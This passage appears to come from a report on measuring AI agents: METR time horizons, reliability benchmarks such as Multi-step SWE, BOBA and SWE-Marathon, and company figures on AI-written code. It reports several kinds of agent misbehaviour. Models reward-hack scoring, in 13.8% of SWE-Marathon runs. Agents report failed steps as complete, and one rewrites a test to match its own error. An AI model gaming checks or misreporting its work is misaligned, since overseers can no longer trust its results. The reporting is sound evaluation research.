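Reward hacking has caused METR even more trouble than the shortage of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could finish jobs of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

Suppose, for example, that a model tries a long task six times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails twice, and twice gets a passing score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Its success rate is 33% (2 out of 6) if the cheated attempts count as failures, 67% (4 out of 6) if they count as successes, and 50% (2 out of 4) if METR leaves them out. The same six attempts can put the task above the model's 50% horizon, below it or exactly on it. When this happens on many of the longest tasks, the results do little to determine where the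 curve lies.

None of the three ways to score an attempt in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving such attempts out assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, but a model may be most likely to cheat on the tasks it can't solve.

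The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress, and it comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people review suspicious attempts before it publishes a result. These checks can find cheating, but they can't show what the model would have done without it.

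### The tasks, the testers and the 50% mark

The writer Nathan Witkin and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are among the chart's best-known critics. They object that the tasks are artificial, that the human testers are few and unrepresentative, and that success half the time is a low bar.

METR accepts much of what critics say about the tasks. It calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic score, but it disputes that this undermines the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but they improved at a similar rate on both messier and less messy tasks. The researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth,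 with a doubling time of only about 70 days.

This is a better defence of the rate of improvement than of the horizon itself. Even the messiest tasks in that comparison were scored automatically, so it could not show how fast models improve at work that can't be scored that way. In later research, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

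AI companies may also train their models on work that resembles the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original set, observed that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that decided the top scores. Most were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning jobs, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was improving its Codex models in those areas. The post warned that progress in the areas companies care about most may not carry over to others, though it did not accuse them of training for METR's chart. METR's larger sets depend less on any single task, but they still concentrate on fields in which AI companies have a strong commercial interest.

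The complaint about human testers has some merit. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. METR excluded the failures when it calculated how long tasks take. It answers that its testers are skilled professionals, mostly graduates of leading universities. It also says its times probably overestimate what an expert would need, because the testers lack the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours.

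*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. When a person gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than that, and accounting for such failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

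The doubling time is steadier because it depends only on the ratio between one model's horizon and another's. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves and the ratios stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger testers, a possibility the public data could not rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

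Human time seems to be a reasonable measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the chart, reanalyses METR's data and finds that the logarithm of human time is a good guide to which tasks are hard for models. A single smooth curve fits less well between 2 and 30 minutes, where there is a kink in the data. This matters little for the newest models' 50% horizons, but the 27-minute estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls within that range.

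METR replies that the choice of a 50% mark barely affects the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The reply is sound about growth, but an employer who needs work to be right four times in five should look at the 80% horizon, which for Claude Opus 4.5 was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

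### Job length inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on tasks that their own staff give to agents. In November 2026, the author and investor Ramez Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compared these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models that has risen by about five points for each doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

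OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports the general picture with estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If GPT-6 Astra has an even chance of completing a week-long task, 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks looks surprisingly low. Faisal notes that OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

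METR's formula can turn OpenAI's percentages into rough horizons. Taking the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the curve through the two success rates gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

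The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve flatter. These numbers are rough, because a curve through two points gives no margin of error and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But they agree with Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than you would expect from METR's chart.

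The two sources may not measure the same thing. METR measures a job by how long it takes a newcomer, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know its code. In a small test, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At the 50% level, the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra are about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data, so the difference between newcomers and insiders could explain nearly the whole gap, but only at the top of METR's range. It can't fully explain the gaps of 33 and 41 times that Naam reports at 80%, though those gaps compare the company data with horizons predicted from a general index rather than measured by METR.

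The tasks also differ. METR checks that its tasks are clear and that its scoring works. A researcher at OpenAI may ask for something vague or impossible, or the agent's tools may break, and the agent then fails for reasons that have little to do with the length of the job. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and he says the correction does not change his overall conclusions much.

Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind employees delegate. OpenAI warned that employees may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно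 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they now delegate harder work, the figures understate the models' progress. METR uses the same tasks for every model within each version of its test, which makes them better suited to measuring change.

Naam is right that a 40-hour time horizon does not mean a company can hand AI a week of an employee's work. METR says much the same about its measure, so the company data do not show that the chart is wrong about what it is meant to measure. The slow growth at 80% is a more serious challenge. A fixed difference between newcomers and insiders would shorten every horizon at OpenAI by the same factor without slowing growth. Either the staff are delegating harder jobs, or agents are becoming dependable at real work more slowly than they are learning to finish long tasks some of the time.

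### Extending the trend to a work year

People often extend METR's line to estimate when AI could finish a job that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from a 40-hour week, the horizon would have to grow 50-fold, which is about 5.6 doublings. That would take about 20 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 40 months at the original rate of one every seven months. Counting from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the dates would be around May 2028 and January 2030.

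A work month of 167 hours is two doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in 2027 at either rate. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to pass that mark between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The best models are ahead of that forecast if the estimated lengths of the new tasks are about right.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes a more careful extrapolation of the same kind. It leaves out models whose 50% horizon is above 16 hours, then redraws the trend 10,000 times with different random selections of models to get a range of dates for each mark. According to the paper, this range does not include uncertainty about METR's tasks, and the dates show when AI would reach each mark if the trend continued. They are not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

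The forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the rate of progress. The work-week estimate has an interval of 18 to 220 hours, or 3.6 doublings, so the date when AI can finish a work-year job could fall anywhere in a range of about 13 months, even if the speed of progress doesn't change. OpenAI's real tasks give a starting point of 2.2 hours and a later date. A work year is 9.8 doublings from there, which would take about four years at five months per doubling.

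Nobody is likely to check such a prediction the way METR checked its first tasks, by timing people. Timing three people on a single 2,000-hour job would take 6,000 hours, more than twice the total for all the human attempts in the original study.

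## Reliability over repeated attempts and many steps

An agent with a 50% time horizon of a work week fails about half of all week-long tasks. Its time horizon is the same whether it always completes certain tasks and never completes others, or succeeds and fails at random. The first kind of agent is more useful because an employer can learn which tasks to give it, whereas somebody has to check everything the second kind does.

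An agent's reliability is how consistently it succeeds over repeated attempts and many dependent steps, and how accurately it reports its own failures. This differs from capability, which only concerns what the agent can do at least some of the time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

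pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Researchers don't know p. They run a task n times, count the successes c, and calculate what would happen if they picked k of those n runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. Only one consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35, all three runs succeed, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. This agent will almost always produce a working version for a programmer who can test three and keep the best one, but it will usually fail a company that needs the same job done correctly three nights in a row.

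*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats success on repeated attempts as one of three kinds of consistency. It also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to anyone auditing its work, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so these measures mean little without a success rate.

An average success rate can't be put straight into the formulas either. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of all attempts. The first has an even chance on every task, so its pass^4 is about 6%. The second always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^4 is 50%. Real agents seem closer to the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, with the agent succeeding every time or failing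 every time. About 60% would have been unanimous if the runs had been independent.

Another reanalysis that Zhao cites recalculated the 50% time horizon, counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all four of four runs. This horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual one. An agent needs an 84% success rate on each run to have an even chance of four successes in a row. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, tasks with that success rate are about 17 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the gap would be about 17-fold if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. The measured gap is much smaller, which suggests that an agent that has completed a task once will probably complete it again.

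### Errors over many steps

A long job also requires many different steps to go right. If each of 15 steps has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 21% (0.9^15). At 99% per step, it is 86%. An agent's chance of finishing drops below 50% at 7 steps with 90% accuracy per step, and at 69 steps with 99%. When accuracy is already high, a small gain per step therefore allows much longer jobs.

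Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

T50, the 50% time horizon, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

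Ord found that this formula fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, fairly close to the predicted third. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

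People did better than the formula predicts. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A 12-hour task is eight times as long, so a constant failure rate would mean a 0.4% success rate (0.5^8), but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay predicts 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but the human data also combine testers of different ability, which would produce a similar pattern.

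Claude Opus 4.5 fits the model badly. Its 50% horizon on METR's older tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 33 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. For long tasks, the model's predictions are too low. It predicts that Opus 4.5 will complete a ten-hour task 24% of the time, while METR's curve gives 39%.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a formula that allows the failure rate to change during a task. Ord concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as the task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the early stages of a long job would be increasingly likely to finish.

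But the same pattern appears if some tasks are harder than others, as Ord pointed out in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 2 hours 10 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, roughly a sixth as long. Most of its failures on short tasks come from the hard half, and most of its successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

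Zhao proves that a success curve of the kind METR uses cannot show that failure rates fall within a task, however precise the data, because a mixture of tasks could always produce the same curve. Repeated runs provide a better test. With a constant failure rate, two attempts at a one-hour task would both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task would be rarer than succeeding once at a two-hour task.

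In METR's data, Zhao found no model that clearly showed a falling rate. The five strongest models in the older data showed signs of a rising one, as would happen if errors accumulated. This evidence is weak because it depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that tasks of every length have the same mix of easy and hard ones. On METR's newer tasks, the result also disappeared when Zhao used only those for which METR had timed people. The simplest explanation for the poor fit of Ord's model is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, which the many unanimous runs also suggest.

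### Building on its own work

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task on code that people wrote. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, set 69 tasks with a total of 574 steps, and every step after the first starts from whatever code the agent has produced so far. In one task the agent takes an interpreter for the programming language Lua, which it writes itself, from version 5.1 to version 5.5. It has two to four hours for each step. Hidden tests check the new features and usually the old ones as well, and a task counts as solved only if every step passes. Zeng and colleagues, who work at the company Klavis AI, ran each of nine models four times on every task. These are the results for six of them:

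| Model | Whole tasks solved | Tasks solved at least once in four runs | Single steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better on whole tasks than its 56.8% success rate per step would predict if steps were independent. The median task has eight steps, and the chance of passing eight independent steps at that rate is about 1%. Its actual success rate on whole tasks was 18.5% because failures cluster. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

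An agent can fail successive steps because the whole task is hard or because a fault in one step breaks the next. Zeng and colleagues can't yet separate these causes, because agents would also need to attempt each step from correct code. Most runs went wrong early. In the first fifth of a task, 54.7% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs had passed every step so far, compared with 19.2% in the last fifth. The biggest drop came between the first fifth and the second.

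*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) used smaller requests and longer chains. The two Amazon researchers took 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects. Agents received one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and never learned whether the previous one had passed the hidden tests. On average, ten models completed 95% of the requests as standalone tasks. When the requests were chained, the project passed every test at the end of 51% of the chains. In 39% of the chains, the agent also never missed a request or broke something on the way. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both chain measures, with 66.7% and 55.8%.

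Here compounding explains the result well. At 95% reliability per request, 36% of 20-request chains (0.95^20) would have no mistakes, close to the actual 39%. The requests in a chain are probably more alike in difficulty than the steps in Multi-step SWE. An agent that is right 19 times out of 20 will usually make a mistake somewhere in 20 requests, even if the length of the job doesn't make each request harder.

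*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes a way to test whether the length of a task itself makes the work harder. The test runs an agent on each stage of a task from correct earlier work, multiplies the success rates, and compares the product with the agent's success rate on the whole task. Four stages at 80% each give an expected rate of 41%. An agent that completes the whole task 41% of the time has no special difficulty with length. If it completes the task only 10% of the time, failures on the individual stages don't fully explain the result. The paper measures the gap as ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.4, where zero would mean no gap.

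We can't tell from the gap alone whether, for example, the agent lost track of its goal or an early mistake damaged the later stages. Peng and colleagues found no published study that makes the whole comparison, but some cover part of it. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs in 100 chains, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. Long jobs can therefore be harder than their parts, mainly after something has already gone wrong.

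The largest tasks in these experiments come from *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 20 tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They include rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another programming language and building a working copy of the chat program Slack. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, running each combination five times on every task. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks on average. The models date from the first half of 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 among the newest, so current ones may do better.

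Desai and colleagues also found reward hacking in 13.8% of the runs, counting any run in which the agent took at least one step toward cheating. In 10.2% of the runs, the agent submitted work that included a cheat. None of the 132 submitted cheats they identified earned a passing score, because the benchmark had several layers of protection. GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. These figures are minimums, because the audit would miss any cheat that left no trace in the records.

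Long jobs also overflow a model's context window. On SWE-Marathon, one harness succeeded in none of the 71 runs in which it summarized its earlier work, compared with 8.9% of its runs without a summary. Peng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that summaries cause failure, since an agent that is already struggling will produce more text and be more likely to need a summary.

### Mistakes that agents don't notice

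On Multi-step SWE, agents rarely fail because they run out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models the typical failed step used 24% to 37% of the time allowed. Running out of time was more common in SWE-Marathon, where the jobs are much larger. It accounted for 31% of the failures that the researchers classified, and stopping too early for 8%.

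Zeng and colleagues read a sample of 2,157 final reports to find out why agents stopped. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a missing feature or a failing check and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. Agents gave the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3% of the reports.

An agent's report of success was weak evidence that a step had succeeded. Steps reported as complete without reservation still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Some models' reports were more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall and 26% of those it reported as complete. Grok 4.7's reports were almost uninformative, since it failed 86% of its steps overall and 82% of those it reported as complete.

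Many of these reports were probably not deliberate deception. An agent usually stops when its own tests pass, but if it has misread the request, its tests contain the same misreading. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test that put an email command's arguments in the wrong order, then changed the program to match, although a document in its workspace gave the correct order. In another run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program for laying out web pages that passed all the public tests but gave some elements the wrong size in one kind of layout. The public tests included 2 cases of that layout, and the hidden tests included 22.

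Successful runs of the same steps were more likely than failed ones to compare the program with something the agent had not written. In one task to modernize an old application, a failed GPT-6 Astra run upgraded a software library that nobody had asked it to change, and two web requests began to reach the wrong part of the program. A successful run made the same upgrade, but then compared the application's behaviour with the original, noticed the difference and reversed the change.

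When an agent works through a chain of requests, later work builds on any mistake that goes unnoticed. Cuadron and Gupta found that after an unnoticed failure, the next request failed about 18 percentage points more often. Part of this increase is because hard requests tend to cluster, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agent started from the developers' correct code. Agents seldom went back to fix earlier mistakes, and only 14% to 33% of failing tests were ever repaired.

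Messy code might seem an equally good explanation, because agents' code also gets worse as they add to it. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark called SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs, the code became more verbose in about as many, and no agent completed any of the 36 problems. Maintainers reject many working patches for similar faults.

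Cuadron and Gupta tested this explanation by giving agents the same request on two versions of a project, one written by developers and one written by the agent and confirmed by hidden tests. The agent's version reduced success by about one point on average, so over 20 requests, undetected mistakes did much more harm than untidy code. The benchmark does not measure readability, and many of its projects are small, so decay could still become a serious problem in a large program that agents maintain for years.

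Security flaws are particularly easy to miss, because a program can do everything its users ask and still allow things it shouldn't. Suppose a shop's website shows each order on a page whose URL ends in the order number. A test confirms that a customer can see her own order, number 1041. If the program never checks that the order belongs to her, she can change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's name and address. The code still passes its tests unless somebody wrote one for this case.

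The success rates in this section are therefore weak evidence that the code is safe to put online. Cuadron and Gupta describe their benchmark as a measure of whether code passes fixed tests, not of whether it is ready for real use. Compounding also matters more for security, because an attacker needs only one weak point. If a website has 200 such pages and each has an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 13%.

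### Making a reliable system from an unreliable model

A system can be reliable even if the model it uses isn't. Programmers make mistakes too, and companies depend on tests and reviews to catch them. An agent can run tests, try again after a failure, and have another model review its work, all at a lower cost than would be practical with people.

Retrying can make an agent much more reliable, but the quality of the checks limits how much. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a test accepts every correct result and rejects every wrong one. After five attempts, the chance of at least one correct result is 99% (1 − 0.4^5), and the test identifies it. Now suppose the test still accepts every correct result but misses a fifth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it passes on average 60 correct results and 8 wrong ones, so 88% of what it accepts is right.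 Further attempts don't improve that figure, because each has the same chance of producing a wrong result that passes.

The attempts must also fail independently, and often they don't. If each of Claude Opus 5.5's runs on Multi-step SWE had an independent 18.5% chance of success, the model would solve 56% of the tasks at least once in four runs, but it solved 31.9%. Using different models also helps less than one might hope, because their failures overlap. In the first round of Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, all ten models failed on 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If their failures had been unrelated, fewer than one chain in the whole benchmark would have fallen into either group.

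Models were poor reviewers in the same study. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them correct, and on average their judgments were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong work. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. No model was more than 15 percentage points more likely to accept correct work than wrong work.

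A reviewer with an advantage of that size might accept 95% of correct work and 80% of wrong work. If 60% of the original work is correct, 64% of the work this reviewer accepts will be correct. The test was hard because all the wrong work came from agents that had already judged it good enough to submit. A second model may still catch more obvious mistakes, but once an agent has checked its own work, the second model's approval adds very little evidence that the work is correct.

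An outside check works better. When a request failed, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one attempt at a repair. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than if the mistake had never happened. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. After eight rounds of the bare message, more than 40% of the mistakes remained.

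The check doesn't need to be perfect. When it wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, completion fell by at most two points, because agents usually left working code alone. But the researchers had hidden tests for every request, which a company seldom has for software that doesn't exist yet. Without such tests, somebody has to try the new feature and report what is wrong, ideally before the agent builds anything else on it.

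Formal proof can replace the tests for some kinds of software. A person states mathematically what a program must do, and a proof checker, which is a fairly small program, checks a proof that the code does it for every possible input. The agent can write both the code and the proof, because the checker will reject a faulty proof.

The specification for the earlier function, which splits a customer's bill into instalments, might require n payments that add up to the total. The version that loses a cent could then not be proved correct, even if nobody had thought to test it on 1,000 cents in three parts. But a function that charges the whole bill in the first month and nothing afterwards would also meet that specification. Adding a rule that no two payments may differ by more than a cent would exclude it. With a proof, people don't need to trust the agent's code, but they still have to state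 correctly what they want, which is hardest for work that depends on taste or judgement.

Checks and retries also depend on being able to undo mistakes. Code in a test environment can be thrown away, but an agent acting on live systems may do damage before any check runs. Retrying can also cause harm. If an agent refunds a customer and crashes before recording the refund, its replacement may pay the customer again. Jarmak recommends giving each such action a permanent identifier, so the payment system can recognize the repeat and return the original result.

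Jarmak also analyses a real database incident in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the data needed for recovery. Instructions to the agent offer little protection in such a case, because a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of its permissions. A backup that the agent can't change would survive even if the agent completely misunderstood its instructions.

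## AI-written code at work

Many companies already let agents write most of their code despite these weaknesses, and several publish the share of code that AI writes. That share doesn't show how much more software they finish with AI.

### What "AI wrote 90% of the code" means

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. That was up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic reported a higher figure in autumn 2026, when it filed with US regulators to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the newspaper Business Standard. From July to September, the company's engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per person per day as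 in 2024.

The news site Infobae points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution. It could be a line, a single edit or a whole set of changes, and the choice can greatly alter the result. Suppose a team merges ten changes. An agent writes nine of 20 lines each, and a programmer writes a difficult one of 320 lines. AI has written 90% of the changes but only 36% of the lines.

Edited code raises a similar problem. If an agent drafts 100 lines and a programmer rewrites 40, a company could credit AI with all of the code or 60% of it. Infobae adds that the filing does not make clear how much of Claude's code is used without human edits.

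Loose definitions probably explain some odd changes in the published figures. In October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his prediction that AI would write 90% of code had already come true inside the company, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code*. But PitchBook's *Anthropic*, an investment analysis from the second quarter of 2026, gives the company's figure as more than 80%. Claude's share is unlikely to have fallen in between.

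Comparisons between companies are also unreliable because their figures measure different things. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* lists figures from several firms and notes that some refer to new code, others to code the company shipped or to work done with AI's help. Microsoft's estimate of 20% to 30% covers code inside the company's repositories, so a company with decades of old code could have AI write every new line for a year and still report a low share.

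Anthropic's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code by volume, the 10% written by people would still be 4.5 times as much per engineer as in 2024. People are unlikely to be writing that much more themselves. For them to write no more than the 2024 average, Claude's share would have to be at least about 98% (1 − 1/45). Either "more than 90%" considerably understates Claude's share or the two figures measure different things.

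Anthropic warns in the filing that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics, which come from internal systems. It has a strong incentive to report high numbers because it sells Claude Code and was trying to attract investors. The newsletter thezvi reads the filing as showing that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, although the company also warns that this could be dangerous if it speeds up progress. The figures are probably accurate by Anthropic's own definitions, since a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors, but outsiders can't do much with the figures without those definitions.

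### A 90% share with an 18% gain

Even if the share of code written by AI were perfectly defined, the gain in finished work could be small. For example, a programmer might finish ten changes in a 40-hour week. Each takes her one hour to write and three hours of other work, such as finding out what the customer wants, discussing the design, testing the result and reviewing colleagues' code.

She then starts using an agent that writes 90% of the lines. Writing the other 10% herself takes six minutes per change, and she spends another 18 minutes describing the job and reading the agent's code. The writing that used to take an hour now takes 24 minutes, so a change takes 3.4 hours instead of 4. She now finishes 11.8 changes a week, or 18% more. If the agent wrote everything instantly and she never had to read it, she would finish 13.3, or 33% more than she did without the agent.

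Her output of code could grow much faster than that. If the agent writes twice as many lines per change as she used to, perhaps because it adds more tests and comments, her weekly volume rises to 2.4 times its old level while her finished work still rises 18%. She could also add to the volume by asking the agent for short-lived scripts and prototypes that she would never have bothered to write by hand. At an AI company, much of the code may run an experiment once and never become a product, so its effect on research is a separate question from its volume.

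### Counting AI's code from outside

Researchers can't inspect the private code of Google or Anthropic, but they can look for AI-written code in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period studied, 17% of the pull requests contained traceable signs of AI-written code. The same search found none in the first quarter of 2024, before agents were in use, so false alarms are probably rare. The 17% figure is a minimum, because a programmer who copies code from a chat assistant may leave no trace.

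In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-generated Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) by 170,000 developers on GitHub. The classifier labeled about 29% of Python functions in the United States as AI-generated. In February 2026, METR (2026) put the share of all GitHub commits from Claude Code alone at about 4%.

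These measures are all far below the shares that AI companies report, but they don't disprove any company's figure, because they are based on different units and different times. Staff at AI companies also have unusually easy access to the newest models. The measures are better evidence against applying one company's 90% to programming as a whole.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that, in public code, developers later change or remove more of what agents write than of what humans write. This may be because the agents' code is poor, or because developers use agents more in young projects, where all code changes quickly.

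Often nobody except the contributor reviews AI-assisted code before it is merged. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI's help and found that 79% of the merged ones had received no review or comment from anyone else. In the AI developers' repositories, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

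### The Bun port

The most impressive large job that an agent system has finished in public view is the translation of Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun is a popular toolkit for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate all 535,496 lines. The work took 11 days, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

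In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust because it kept crashing or leaking memory. In Zig, programmers have to write the code that releases memory the program no longer needs. Forgetting to release memory causes a leak, and releasing the same memory twice can cause a crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects many of these mistakes.

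The existing program already defined nearly everything the new one should do. Sumner told the agents to keep the same structure and translate file by file, so they didn't have to choose features or design an architecture. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned their discussion into a guide. Other agents studied how long the program needed each piece of data. Sumner then tried the whole procedure on 3 files before running it on all 1,448.

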